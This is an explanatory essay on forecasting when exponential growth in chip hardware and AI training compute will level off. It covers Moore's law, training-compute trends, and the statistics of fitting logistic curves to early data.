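# Can early growth trends reveal the ceiling of computer hardware and AI training compute?

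## Doublings, ceilings and what training compute is made of

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, as a colony of bacteria does while its food lasts. Two quantities in computing have grown this way for long enough that people plan around them. The number of transistors that manufacturers fit on a chip has climbed since the early 1960s, and the amount of arithmetic used to train the largest AI models has climbed much faster since about 2010. Neither can keep growing for ever, and forecasters would like to know where each will stop and whether they can work that out from the record so far or from the physics of chips.

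### Exponential and logistic growth

An exponential has the formula y(t) = y₀·e^(rt), where y₀ is the starting value, t is time and r is the growth rate. The doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r, and it stays the same however large the quantity gets. Ten doublings multiply the starting value by 1,024, or about a thousand. An order of magnitude, a factor of ten, takes about 3.3 doublings. A quantity that grows fivefold each year, a rate that matters below, has r = ln 5 ≈ 1.61 per year and a doubling time of 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

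People usually plot such quantities on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

Real quantities run into something eventually. The standard description of growth with a ceiling is the logistic curve, which follows the equation

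dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

Here dy/dt is the growth per unit of time, and K is the ceiling, the level at which y finally settles. The bracket is the share of the ceiling still unused. Without it, growth would be exponential. The bracket reduces growth to 99% of the exponential rate when y is 1% of K, and to 10% when y is 90% of K.

Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000, starts at 1, and at first doubles about once a year. After five years it has reached 31, while an exponential with no ceiling would have reached 32. After ten years the logistic is at 506 and the exponential at 1,024, and after thirteen they are at 891 and 8,192. The logistic's growth per year increases until the inflection point, just before year ten and at half the ceiling, where it peaks at about 173 (r·K/4) and then declines.

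The *percentage* growth rate, however, falls from the beginning, though at first too slowly to notice. So on a logarithmic scale, the S-curve becomes a line that starts almost straight and gradually bends towards the horizontal.

Anyone who knew the ceiling K could calculate the number of doublings left from today's level y as log₂(K/y). A ceiling a thousand times today's level would leave about ten doublings.

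### What Moore counted

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a computer chip is a piece of silicon that carries many of them. Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit area of chip. Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratories at Fairchild Semiconductor and later moved to Intel, began with something other than the steady doubling of density that many people take "Moore's law" to mean.

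Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a chip should have if each component is to cost as little as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, which makes each one cheaper. Past a certain size, though, too many chips come out of the factory with a defect, and the cost per component rises again. Somewhere in between lies the cheapest size. In 1965 it was about 50 components, and Moore observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason why this should not continue for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. His graph, as EEJournal points out, had just five data points on a logarithmic axis. (Ten doublings of 50 come to 51,200. The figure of 65,000 is much closer to two to the sixteenth power, which suggests that Moore read it off his line.)

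The same paper discusses density separately. The manufacturing tolerances of 1965 already allowed transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which Moore calculated would fit a quarter of a million components per square inch. A chip with 65,000 components would then need only about a quarter of a square inch. Moore thought manufacturers could achieve the thousandfold rise in components per chip that he forecast without finer printing, by making larger chips with fewer defects and wasting less space on wiring.

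According to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*, Moore told an engineering conference in 1975 that his projection had come true. He credited better photolithography (the printing of circuits with light), larger wafers, improved processes and "circuit and device cleverness". His newer data also included more microprocessors, which were somewhat less dense than memory chips. From then on he expected a doubling every two years instead of every year, which reduces growth over a decade from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32. Writers often credit the two-year figure to the 1965 paper, as an article on hardware and AI in the magazine Asterisk does.

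Since then "Moore's law" has become a loose name for several trends that don't necessarily move together. The number of transistors on a chip is their density multiplied by the chip's area, so a manufacturer can raise it by making the chip larger, without shrinking the transistors. Speed is a separate trend and can be measured in two ways. Clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second, has been flat since 2004, according to Asterisk, but the number of arithmetic operations a chip completes per second has kept rising because newer chips carry out more of them in parallel.

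For AI, the relevant speed is that second kind. It is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that raw machine-learning performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. The causes it lists include higher transistor density, better chip designs and less precise arithmetic. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles how many operations a chip can do per second.

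Price-performance, the computation obtained per dollar, also has its own trend. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), yet Epoch AI estimates that the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Since the price rose sixfold, the H100 is about a hundred times faster than the P100, but its transistor density did not rise a hundredfold.

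Even for price-performance alone, the growth rate depends on what is measured. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years across generations of chips since the early 2010s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds a doubling every 1.7 years for the average dollar spent on AI chips since 2023. That growth was uneven, with almost no gain until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

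In a passage from his 1975 paper that WikiChip quotes, Moore reported separately on circuit complexity, cost per function and the performance of whole systems.

### The four factors of training compute

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, after each batch. All of this is arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training one model. It is a total, whereas FLOP/s is a rate; the two relate as distance does to speed. It is also a product of four factors:

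training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × training time

Training compute depends on the share of peak performance that chips achieve, because they spend part of a training run waiting for data from memory or other chips. When GPT-4 was new, Asterisk put the achievable share at 30 to 75% at best.

An H100 chip has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If 100,000 such chips achieve half of that peak for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 8,640,000, or about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These numbers are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours to train, which is 102 days on 100,000 chips.

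Training compute is the product of these factors, so its total number of doublings is the sum of theirs. Doubling the number of chips, the speed of each chip or the length of the run adds one doubling of training compute. But the factors don't all have the same room to grow. A run that already achieves half of its chips' peak speed can gain at most one doubling from using them better. Training time is also awkward to extend, since the largest runs already last months and a company may see little profit in spending years on a single model. That leaves the number of chips, which depends largely on money, factories and electricity, and the peak speed of each chip, which depends partly on transistor density.

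By convention, the figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, which can be large. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. A newer model therefore may not be higher on the chart, even if the company's total compute use is rising.

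### How fast it grows, and how high it stands

The newest figures come from Epoch AI's dashboard as of November 2026. Training compute for frontier language models, those among the largest of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is the 5.2-month doubling time calculated above. The trend among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold over that period, or about thirteen doublings.

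Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times for annual growth. Because growth compounds, the gap between the two ends widens each year. Over five years, the low end gives a factor of 1,024 and the high end a factor of 7,776, a difference of almost three doublings.

Other samples give similar growth rates. For 428 notable models since 2010, a wider group that includes image recognition and game-playing systems, Epoch AI's headline figure is 4.4 times a year, and its regression gives 4.7. Epoch's estimates for some individual language models show how much training compute has grown at the frontier. The table's last column is calculated from the one before it.

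| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Doublings above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.1 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 9.4 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 10.7 |

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is still the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list. Training compute grew a little more than fourfold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which is at the low end of the interval.

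These numbers are all estimates. When a developer discloses the size of the model and its dataset, or the chips used and the length of the training run, Epoch AI calculates compute from those. When the developer discloses too little, Epoch may infer compute from the model's scores on standard tests. On models whose compute Epoch knows, this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about six months of growth at the current pace.

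Revisions can be larger. A mid-2025 list from Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of its figure in the table, and Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat above its figure in the table. The Grok 4 estimate rests largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague". The slope of a line fitted to hundreds of models can still be about right despite such errors, but the estimates for the most recent few models are much less certain.

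Data on the most recent training runs are sparse because companies that sell access to closed models seldom disclose how much compute they used. Most of the leading closed models of 2026 have no published estimate. If the fivefold trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run in November 2026 would have used around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but outsiders cannot check whether any run did. The record has stood since July 2025, which could mean either that a plateau has begun or that larger runs have not been disclosed.

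In a report on the trend up to May 2024, Epoch AI compared a plain exponential with versions that change slope or jump at some date, and with hyperbolic growth, which keeps speeding up. For notable models as a whole, none of these alternatives fitted robustly better than the plain exponential. For the ten largest models at any time, a curve in which growth slowed to about 4.2 times a year around 2018 fitted better, although the rate and the date both shifted with the choice of statistical model and the treatment of outliers.

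None of Epoch's candidate curves had a ceiling. Adding one would have been easy, since the logistic equation needs only one more number, the ceiling K, which software can estimate. But can anyone determine the ceiling from the curve while the quantity is still growing?

The alternative is to start from the hardware. There must be some limit to how many transistors fit on a square millimetre of silicon, and an engineer can try to count the doublings between today's chips and that limit. But transistor density is only one determinant of peak chip speed, which is itself only one of the four factors that multiply to give training compute. A physical limit on density therefore may not cap training compute.

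## Why the last few doublings carry most of the growth and most of the evidence

Even a forecaster who knows for certain that a quantity follows a logistic curve, and lacks only the curve's parameters, cannot reliably estimate the ceiling K for most of the climb. Real forecasters face a harder problem because they seldom know the curve's shape, and assuming it may produce what *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) calls "spurious certainty" about the ceiling.

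### The weight of the last doubling

If a quantity starts at 1, its first nine doublings add 511 and the tenth adds 512. Each doubling adds slightly more than all the earlier growth combined, though the difference is negligible if growth starts near zero. If growth stops at a ceiling K, the last doubling (from K/2 to K) supplies half of the final level, the last two supply three quarters, and the last three supply seven eighths. A record that starts near zero and ends at K/8 therefore covers about an eighth of the total growth, however many years it spans.

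The years are spread differently. In the earlier example, with a ceiling of 1,000, a start at 1 and a doubling time of about a year, the quantity takes seven years to reach 114 and three more to reach half the ceiling. The last doubling never finishes, because a logistic curve approaches its ceiling without reaching it. Getting from 50% to 99% of the ceiling takes another 6.6 years. An observer who takes one reading a year will have eight readings before the quantity passes an eighth of its ceiling.

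### A distant ceiling hardly slows growth

The bracket in the logistic equation cuts the growth rate by the fraction y/K, the share of the ceiling already reached. This reduction halves with each doubling further below the ceiling. The last column of the table shows the effect on a quantity that at first grows fivefold a year, the recent pace of frontier training compute.

| Doublings below the ceiling | Shortfall in the growth rate (y/K) | Growth per year, if it began at fivefold |
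|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.2× |
| 2 | 25% | 3.3× |
| 3 | 12.5% | 4.1× |
| 6 | 1.6% | 4.9× |
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.99× |

With only three doublings left, the quantity would still be growing at a rate within Epoch AI's confidence interval of four to six times a year. That interval is for an average over several years, and an estimate for the latest year alone is less certain because it rests on far fewer models. With ten doublings left, the forecaster would have to distinguish growth of 4.99 times a year from growth of 5 times a year.

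A logistic curve falls below its early exponential by the same fraction as its growth rate falls below the initial rate. If E is the value the exponential would have reached by now, then y = E/(1 + E/K), which rearranges to y/E = 1 − y/K. At y = K/8, the curve is therefore 12.5% below the exponential. Epoch's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a gap that small would be undetectable in any single one.

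Once the slowdown becomes visible, it comes on quickly. If the quantity initially grows fivefold a year, it takes about 2.6 years to go from K/64, where growth still looks normal, to K/2, where the annual multiple has fallen by more than half.

### What one reading is worth

A parameter is identifiable if exact data could determine its value, and practically identifiable if realistic, noisy data can. The ceiling of a logistic curve is identifiable because the curve has three unknowns (the starting level, the growth rate and the ceiling), and three exact readings are enough to determine them all.

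The example curve has values of 1, 7.944 and 60.207 at years 0, 3 and 6. The ceiling calculated from these three readings is 1,000, even though the last reading is only 6% of that. If the middle reading is 1% higher, the calculated ceiling drops to about 710. If it is 1% lower, the ceiling rises to about 1,720. If it is 3% lower, the growth rate appears to be rising, so no ceiling fits.

Calculus shows why such small errors do so much damage. The solution of the logistic equation is easiest to handle upside down:

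1/y = (1/K)·(1 − e^(−rt)) + (1/y₀)·e^(−rt)

Hold the starting level y₀ and the growth rate r fixed, and let only K vary. Differentiating both sides gives dy/y² = (1 − e^(−rt))·dK/K². Multiplying by y turns the left side into a proportional change in y, and the result is

d ln y / d ln K = (y/K)·(1 − e^(−rt))

This is the percentage by which a reading changes when the ceiling changes by 1%. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent derivative in a longer form. The second bracket starts at zero because the first reading is y₀ whatever the ceiling is. It climbs to about 0.9 within three doublings and then stays close to 1, so the sensitivity from then on is roughly y/K, the same fraction as above.

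At K/8, raising the ceiling by 1% raises the reading by about 0.12%. At K/64, doubling the ceiling raises the reading by 0.8%, and removing the ceiling raises it by only 1.6%.

To turn sensitivity into a margin of error, statisticians use Fisher information, which measures how tightly data constrain a parameter. For independent readings that all have the same proportional noise σ, the information about ln K is the sum of the squared sensitivities divided by σ². The inverse of the information is a lower bound on the variance of an estimate, as Browning and Simpson (2022), in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, explain, and a parameter about which the data hold no information has infinite variance. The standard error (the typical size of the estimate's miss) is therefore at best

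σ / √(sum of (y/K)² over all readings)

Old readings are weak evidence about the ceiling because information is proportional to the square of sensitivity. A reading taken one doubling earlier has half the sensitivity and so a quarter of the information, and one taken two doublings earlier has a sixteenth. If every doubling contains the same number of readings, the total information is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3. The most recent doubling supplies three quarters of that total, and everything before the most recent three doublings supplies 1/64. So a sixty-year record isn't much better evidence about the ceiling than its last few doublings.

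### A worked example

If a forecaster knows the starting level and growth rate exactly and has two readings per doubling, each with an error of about 20%, the squared sensitivities for a long record add up to 2·(y/K)², where y is the last reading and K is the ceiling. The standard error of ln K is therefore 0.14·K/y.

| Data stop at | Standard error of ln K | Typical error in K, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
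| K/2 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| K/4 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| K/8 | 1.1 | 3 |
| K/64 | 9.1 | 8,500 |

At K/8, one standard error is a factor of 3, and the top of the 95% interval for the ceiling is more than eighty times the bottom. At K/64, the data hold no useful information about the ceiling.

Making the K/64 record as precise as the K/8 record would take 64 times as many readings per doubling, or readings with an eighth of the noise. The forecaster could instead wait for the quantity to climb from K/64 to K/8, which takes about 1.4 years if it initially grows fivefold a year. Extra readings help only if their errors are independent. If several estimates of training compute rest on the same mistaken guess about how busy the chips were, averaging them won't remove the mistake.

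An early record can still rule out a nearby ceiling. In this example, the standard error of the share y/K is about 14 percentage points wherever the data stop. For the record that stops at K/64, the share is 1.6% plus or minus 14 points, which is compatible with no ceiling at all but hardly compatible with one just above the current level. At 95% confidence, such a record would typically exclude ceilings less than about four times the current level. Early data can therefore show that at least two more doublings remain, but not whether the true number is six or sixty.

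In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the starting level and the growth rate from the same readings as the ceiling, so the errors given above are too small. A slightly slower exponential with a slightly higher start can account for part of the bend. With all three numbers unknown, the standard error at K/8 rises from 1.1 to 2.0 if the record covers ten doublings, and to 3.5 if it covers five. These correspond to errors by factors of about 7 and more than 30. Old readings are therefore of some use, because they help to fix the growth rate, and with it the line from which the bend departs.

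### What happens when people try it

John D. Cook ran the experiment in a December 2025 blog post, *Trying to fit a logistic curve*. He drew 16 points at random times from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. He planned to repeat this a thousand times and report the range of estimates. The software failed to produce an estimate when the data stopped at about an eighth of the ceiling, and failed again when the data ran to the inflection point, at half the ceiling.

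The fits succeeded only when the data reached 88% of the ceiling, and their estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With data up to 95%, the estimates ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. More data points narrowed the ranges where the fits worked but did not make the fits work where they had failed.

Cook's noise was large relative to the early data. An error of 0.05 is seven times the true value at the left end of his curve, whereas the worked example above assumes errors in proportion to the level. The fitting software also failed to converge, which is less informative than a wide margin of error. A reader's reply under the post partly addresses both problems by using 10,000 points from the left tail and a Bayesian method, which always returns a range. The estimated growth rate was close, between 0.91 and 1.01 for a true value of 1. The ceiling was still poorly determined, because a higher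 ceiling could be offset by a later midpoint.

Constance Crozier illustrated this in 2020 with an animation that generated noisy points from an S-curve and updated the best fit as each point arrived. The early fits were far off, and the fit was still wrong after more than forty points, when the data had reached the nearly straight middle of the curve. It became accurate once the data began to level off. *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020), a blog post about her animation, adds a working rule from pharmacodynamics, the study of how drugs affect the body: a fitted model will be poor unless the data reach at least 95% of the maximum effect. The post also criticizes the animation for lacking confidence intervals. The criticism is fair, because a shifting best fit is much less misleading if its margin of error shifts with it.

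Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, supply the intervals. They simulated epidemics in which the cumulative number of cases followed a slightly generalised logistic curve with a final size of 20,000. For each setting they made 500 noisy datasets, fitted the model to the first 20, 30 or more time steps (up to 90), and calculated a 95% interval for each parameter. Their measure of uncertainty is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two ends of that interval, so that a score of 1 means a tenfold range. They call a parameter poorly constrained from 1 upwards and tightly constrained below 0.1. (On this scale the K/8 record in the worked example scores 1.9.)

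The data constrained the epidemic's final size less than any other parameter in the model. Records that ended before new cases peaked, which on this curve happens at about half the final size, held little information about it. Under the noisier settings, uncertainty about the final size could even grow as the epidemic began to slow, so a forecaster trying to catch a plateau early may become less sure of the ceiling at the first signs of slowing. The uncertainty fell sharply once the record included some readings from after the peak.

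Different parts of the curve inform different parameters, so the timing of the readings matters as well as their number. Sharp and colleagues tested this on a logistic curve modelled on the regrowth of a coral reef, with a ceiling at which coral covered about 80% of the area. They spread 30 simulated readings over different combinations of an early, a middle and a late date, and treated the starting level as known when estimating the ceiling. When they used only the early and middle dates, the confidence region for the growth rate and the ceiling was what they call "extremely wide", even though the reef had reached more than 80% of its ceiling by the middle date. At the early date it had reached about 10%, and they suggest that readings from that stage may hold no information about the ceiling. Early and middle readings did, however, give a good estimate of the starting level, which middle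 and late readings could not.

### The halfway rule

A more hopeful result comes from a physicist's approach to the same question. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 simulated S-curves and compiled look-up tables that give the uncertainty of the ceiling for a given amount of noise and a given stretch of the curve. His rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling will be off by less than 20%, at 90% confidence. This is close to what the formula above gives. With 10% noise, two readings per doubling and data up to K/2, the standard error is 14%, for a 90% interval of about plus or minus 23%. (In Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, the same rule appears with a confidence level of 95%. He did the simulations with Alain Debecker.)

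A forecast made at the midpoint can be good if the data are clean and the curve is logistic. But to use the rule, the forecaster must know that the data cover half of the curve, and the only way to learn that from the data is to fit the curve. Modis warns that all fitting programs are biased towards ceilings that are too low, and that noisier data make the bias worse. A ceiling that is too low makes the data appear to cover more of the curve than they do, so the look-up tables give a margin of error that is too small.

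Modis's remedy is to run several fits with different weights on the data, often weighting the most recent points heavily, and to keep the one with the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though he points out that this was within the expected error at 95% confidence.

Estimates of the ceiling become more precise further up the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) applies the same kind of look-up table to the cumulative output of American crude oil from traditional wells. The data cover 85% of the fitted curve, so only the last 15% remained to be forecast, and the stated uncertainty of the ceiling is ±2.8% at 95% confidence.

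### A large error in the level can be a small error in time

Forecasters often care more about *when* growth will stop than about how high it will get, and for a quantity that grows quickly this makes a big difference. Far below the ceiling, the logistic curve is approximately

y ≈ K·e^(r(t − t_m))

where t_m is the date of the inflection point. Double K, move t_m later by one doubling time, and the early curve stays the same. This is the exchange that defeated the Bayesian fit to Cook's curve. It also means that an error in the ceiling converts directly into an error in the date:

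error in date = ln(factor by which the ceiling is wrong) / r

If growth is fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 3 in the estimated ceiling shifts the estimated inflection point by about eight months, and an error of a factor of a thousand shifts it by 4.3 years. So if we know only that training compute will level off somewhere between 10²⁹ and 10³² FLOP, we know almost nothing about the level, but we can date the inflection point to within a little over four years. For a quantity that doubles every two years, as in Moore's revised forecast of 1975, the same thousandfold error shifts the inflection point by twenty years.

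Conversely, when compute grows fivefold a year, a forecast that misjudges by one year when growth will stop gets the ceiling wrong by a factor of five. Which error matters depends on the decision. A company deciding how long to keep building data centres needs to know the date, while anyone who wants to know what the largest models will be able to do needs to know the ceiling.

Converting an error in the ceiling into an error in the date adds no evidence. A thousandfold error in the ceiling shifts the date by only 4.3 years, but a record that stops at K/64 cannot limit the error to a thousandfold. Such a record is compatible with growth that has no ceiling, and therefore no date for reaching one. The formula also assumes that growth keeps its early pace until it nears the ceiling. If training compute slowed to a doubling every year on the way up, the same factor of a thousand would take ten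 years to cover.

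## Why fitting an S-curve cannot supply the missing ceiling

The margins of error in the last section apply when the forecaster knows that the curve is logistic. Many other curves also start as an exponential, slow down and level off, and fitting the wrong one can give a badly wrong ceiling even with perfect data.

### Growth with an unspecified damping term

*Sigmoids behaving badly*, by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and Rei England, covers all such curves (sigmoids) with one equation. In the notation used above, it is

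dy/dt = r·H(y)·y

The damping term H(y) is close to 1 when y is close to 0, so growth begins as an exponential with rate r. H falls to 0 as y approaches the ceiling K. (In the paper, the growth rate is k and the ceiling is L.) The logistic curve is the case where H falls linearly with y, as H = 1 − y/K.

Growth per year is proportional to H(y)·y, so it peaks at the inflection point, where that product is largest, and stops at the ceiling, where H reaches zero. Both points depend on H at high levels of y, which an early record hasn't reached. At low levels, H is so close to 1 that we can estimate little except r from the record.

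A forecaster can still try to measure H by dividing the present growth rate by the early one. If the growth rate has dropped by 10%, H is 0.9. But calculating a ceiling from H requires assuming how H will keep falling. The table gives the resulting ceiling for four forms of damping.

| How damping grows | H(y) | Ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all until half the ceiling | min(1, 2 − 2y/K) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
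| With the square of y/K | 1 − (y/K)² | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| In proportion to y/K (logistic) | 1 − y/K | 10 | 3.3 |
| With the square root of y/K | 1 − √(y/K) | 100 | 6.6 |

The highest of these ceilings is 55 times the lowest, although the forecaster's measurement of the slowdown is exact.

The history of the slowdown could show which form is right, but only with more precise data than Epoch AI has for training compute. One doubling ago, the growth rate was still at its early value in the first case, 2.5% below it in the second, 5% below in the third and 7% below in the fourth. If growth began at fivefold a year, it would have been between 4.5 and 5 times a year at that point in all four cases. That whole range lies inside Epoch AI's confidence interval.

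In a similar 1998 study, which Sandberg and colleagues quote, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated series from known growth processes and checked whether a forecaster could recover the right model from them. They found that how well a model fitted the data was an inadequate guide to which process had produced it.

### Ceilings that perfect data cannot separate

The damping term in the table's first row comes from *Sigmoids behaving badly*, where it illustrates a harder problem than noise. The expression min(1, 2 − 2y/K) means the smaller of the two numbers. As long as y is below K/2, the smaller number is 1, so growth is a pure exponential. Above K/2 the equation becomes

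dy/dt = 2r·y·(1 − y/K)

This is a logistic curve with twice the original growth rate, and the quantity joins it at the midpoint. The inflection point is therefore at half the ceiling, as on an ordinary logistic curve, but there is no slowdown before it.

Suppose two quantities start at 1 and double every year under this kind of damping, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of a million. Both reach 256 after eight years, but after eleven years the first is at 944 and the second is at 2,048. A forecaster with infinitely many exact readings from the first eight years still couldn't tell which ceiling applied, because the two curves are identical over that period.

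Three exact readings determine the ceiling of an ordinary logistic curve because its formula links the slight early bend to the final level. In a real process, the early bend and the final level need not be related in this way.

The slowdown can also be abrupt. If the quantity grows fivefold a year, it is still growing at that rate when it reaches half its ceiling, and about eight months later it reaches 90% of that ceiling.

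The halfway point isn't special either. With H = min(1, 10 − 10y/K), growth remains purely exponential until y reaches 90% of the ceiling. The previous section's lower bound, that a clean early record can rule out ceilings less than about four times the current level, assumes a logistic curve. If damping can start late and suddenly, exponential growth up to today is compatible with a ceiling just above today's level.

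Functions with kinks are artificial, but they can roughly approximate real processes whose early and late phases have different causes. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of technology adoption. Marketing textbooks divide the users of a new technology into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. All the early data come from the first two groups. If the majority behaves differently, those data contain no information about how many people will eventually adopt the technology.

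They also simulated an outbreak in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%, with different levels of immunity and incubation periods. Two quite different settings produced the same case numbers for 18 days, after which the curves diverged strongly. Training compute could follow the same pattern if developers had more electricity than they needed until the year they ran short.

Even a record that runs to the inflection point may not reveal the ceiling. The paper plots four curves that are identical up to an inflection point at a level of 0.5, after which H falls at different speeds. The paper's slopes for H (−1, −1.5, −2 and −3) imply ceilings of 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67. The ceiling can also be much higher. If H falls only slightly faster than 1/y after the inflection point, growth per year stays almost constant, and the quantity can climb to any multiple of its present level before it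 stops.

### Noise as a separate obstacle

The ceiling in the kinked example is unidentifiable from readings below K/2, whereas on a logistic curve noise is the only obstacle.

Collecting more data slowly reduces the error if growth follows a logistic curve, but if it follows the kinked curve, more data doesn't help until the quantity passes half its ceiling.

Researchers test for the two problems separately. The test for *structural* identifiability assumes exact data and uses algebra. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025), by Yuganthi Liyanage and colleagues, stresses that a model can pass this test and still fail the practical one. For the practical test, they added random errors to epidemic data at four levels, from 1% to 20%, made a thousand datasets at each level, and checked how far the estimates moved. The coral-reef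 fit by Sharp and colleagues had only the practical problem, since the ceiling remained identifiable.

Measurements of H are especially sensitive to noise because H is a ratio of two estimates, present growth and early growth. Suppose each estimate of training compute has an error of about 20%, and compute grows fivefold a year. Then H, measured from two estimates a year apart, has an error of about 18 percentage points even if the forecaster knows the early growth rate exactly. An error that large would hide a true slowdown of 10%. Sandberg and colleagues add that errors of a fixed size distort the ratio more than errors proportional to the level, and that forecasters who assume normally distributed errors can go badly wrong if large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies.

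### Five readings and five hundred trials

*Sigmoids behaving badly* includes an experiment to show how much outside knowledge can help. The true curve is logistic, with a growth rate of 1, a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0. A simulated forecaster gets five readings, at times −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. The true level is 0.27 at the last reading but below 0.05 at the first three, so the typical error in those three is larger than the quantity being measured.

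The forecaster uses a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of possible values and reweights them by how well each explains the readings. The starting ranges were 0 to 4 for the growth rate, 0 to 2 for the ceiling and −4 to 4 for the time of inflection, with all values in a range equally likely. The experimenters repeated the process 500 times with fresh errors. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88 when the forecaster also had to estimate the growth rate, compared with 1.04 when the forecaster knew it.

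These averages make early forecasting look easier than it is. If the true ceiling were 1, and half of all trials gave 0.5 while the other half gave 1.5, the average would be right but every forecast would be wrong by 50%. Averaging over 500 trials cancels errors in opposite directions, but a real forecaster has only one history. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger.

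The reported standard deviations are 0.14 with the growth rate unknown and 0.19 with it known. If those figures describe how much the estimates vary from trial to trial, the typical error of a forecast, combining scatter and bias, is about 0.18 with the growth rate unknown and 0.19 with it known. Knowing the growth rate removed most of the bias but did not typically make individual forecasts more accurate.

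The starting range for the ceiling also helped. Its midpoint is 1, the true value, so a forecaster who ignored all five readings and chose the midpoint would have estimated the ceiling perfectly. Because the range ended at 2, no estimate could be more than twice the true value. Without such a range, the readings reveal very little about the ceiling. By the Fisher information introduced earlier, when the forecaster knows the growth rate but not the starting level, five readings of this quality give a standard error in ln K of about 2 at best, which means an error in K by a factor of about seven.

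### Where fitted ceilings drift

Sandberg and colleagues describe two biases that often appear when forecasters fit sigmoids to early data. The fitted inflection point tends to fall close to the present, and the fitted ceiling tends towards twice the current level. On a logistic curve, each bias implies the other, because the inflection point comes at half the ceiling. When they refitted a curve to a simulated outbreak as cases accumulated, the predicted inflection point kept moving later with the forecast date until the real one arrived, at about day 20.

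They explain that early data contain only one scale, the current level y. Someone who knows nothing else about the ceiling might reasonably assume a 1/m chance that it exceeds m times y. This gives even odds that the ceiling is above 2y, so 2y is a natural best guess.

But it is a poor guess about today's position on the curve. The example curve with a ceiling of 1,000 takes almost seventeen years to get from 1 to 990 and spends only about three of them between a quarter and three quarters of its ceiling.

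Noise can produce a similar drift. In the previous section's example, where the record stopped at K/64, the estimated share of the ceiling already reached was 1.6%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. If the estimate is one standard error too high, the share comes out at about 16%, and the fitted ceiling is about six times the current level instead of 64 times. If it is one standard error too low, the share is negative and no ceiling fits. A forecaster who discards the failed fits and reports the rest will therefore report ceilings that are mostly too low.

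Marketing researchers noticed a similar problem decades ago with the Bass model, a standard S-curve for the spread of new products. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) notes that when studies estimate the ceiling from the data, it is often close to the number of adopters in the last observed period, which implies that growth nearly stops where the data end.

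Fitted ceilings can also be far too high. In the simulated epidemics of Karami and colleagues, the true final size was 20,000 cases. The shortest record covered 20 time steps, by which point fewer than 1% of those cases had occurred. With the mildest noise, the typical estimate from that record was about 967,000 cases, with a 95% interval from 12,766 to 991,896. The software couldn't try ceilings above a million, so the top of the interval mostly reflects that limit. When early data look like unlimited growth, the fitted ceiling can rise to the highest value the user allows.

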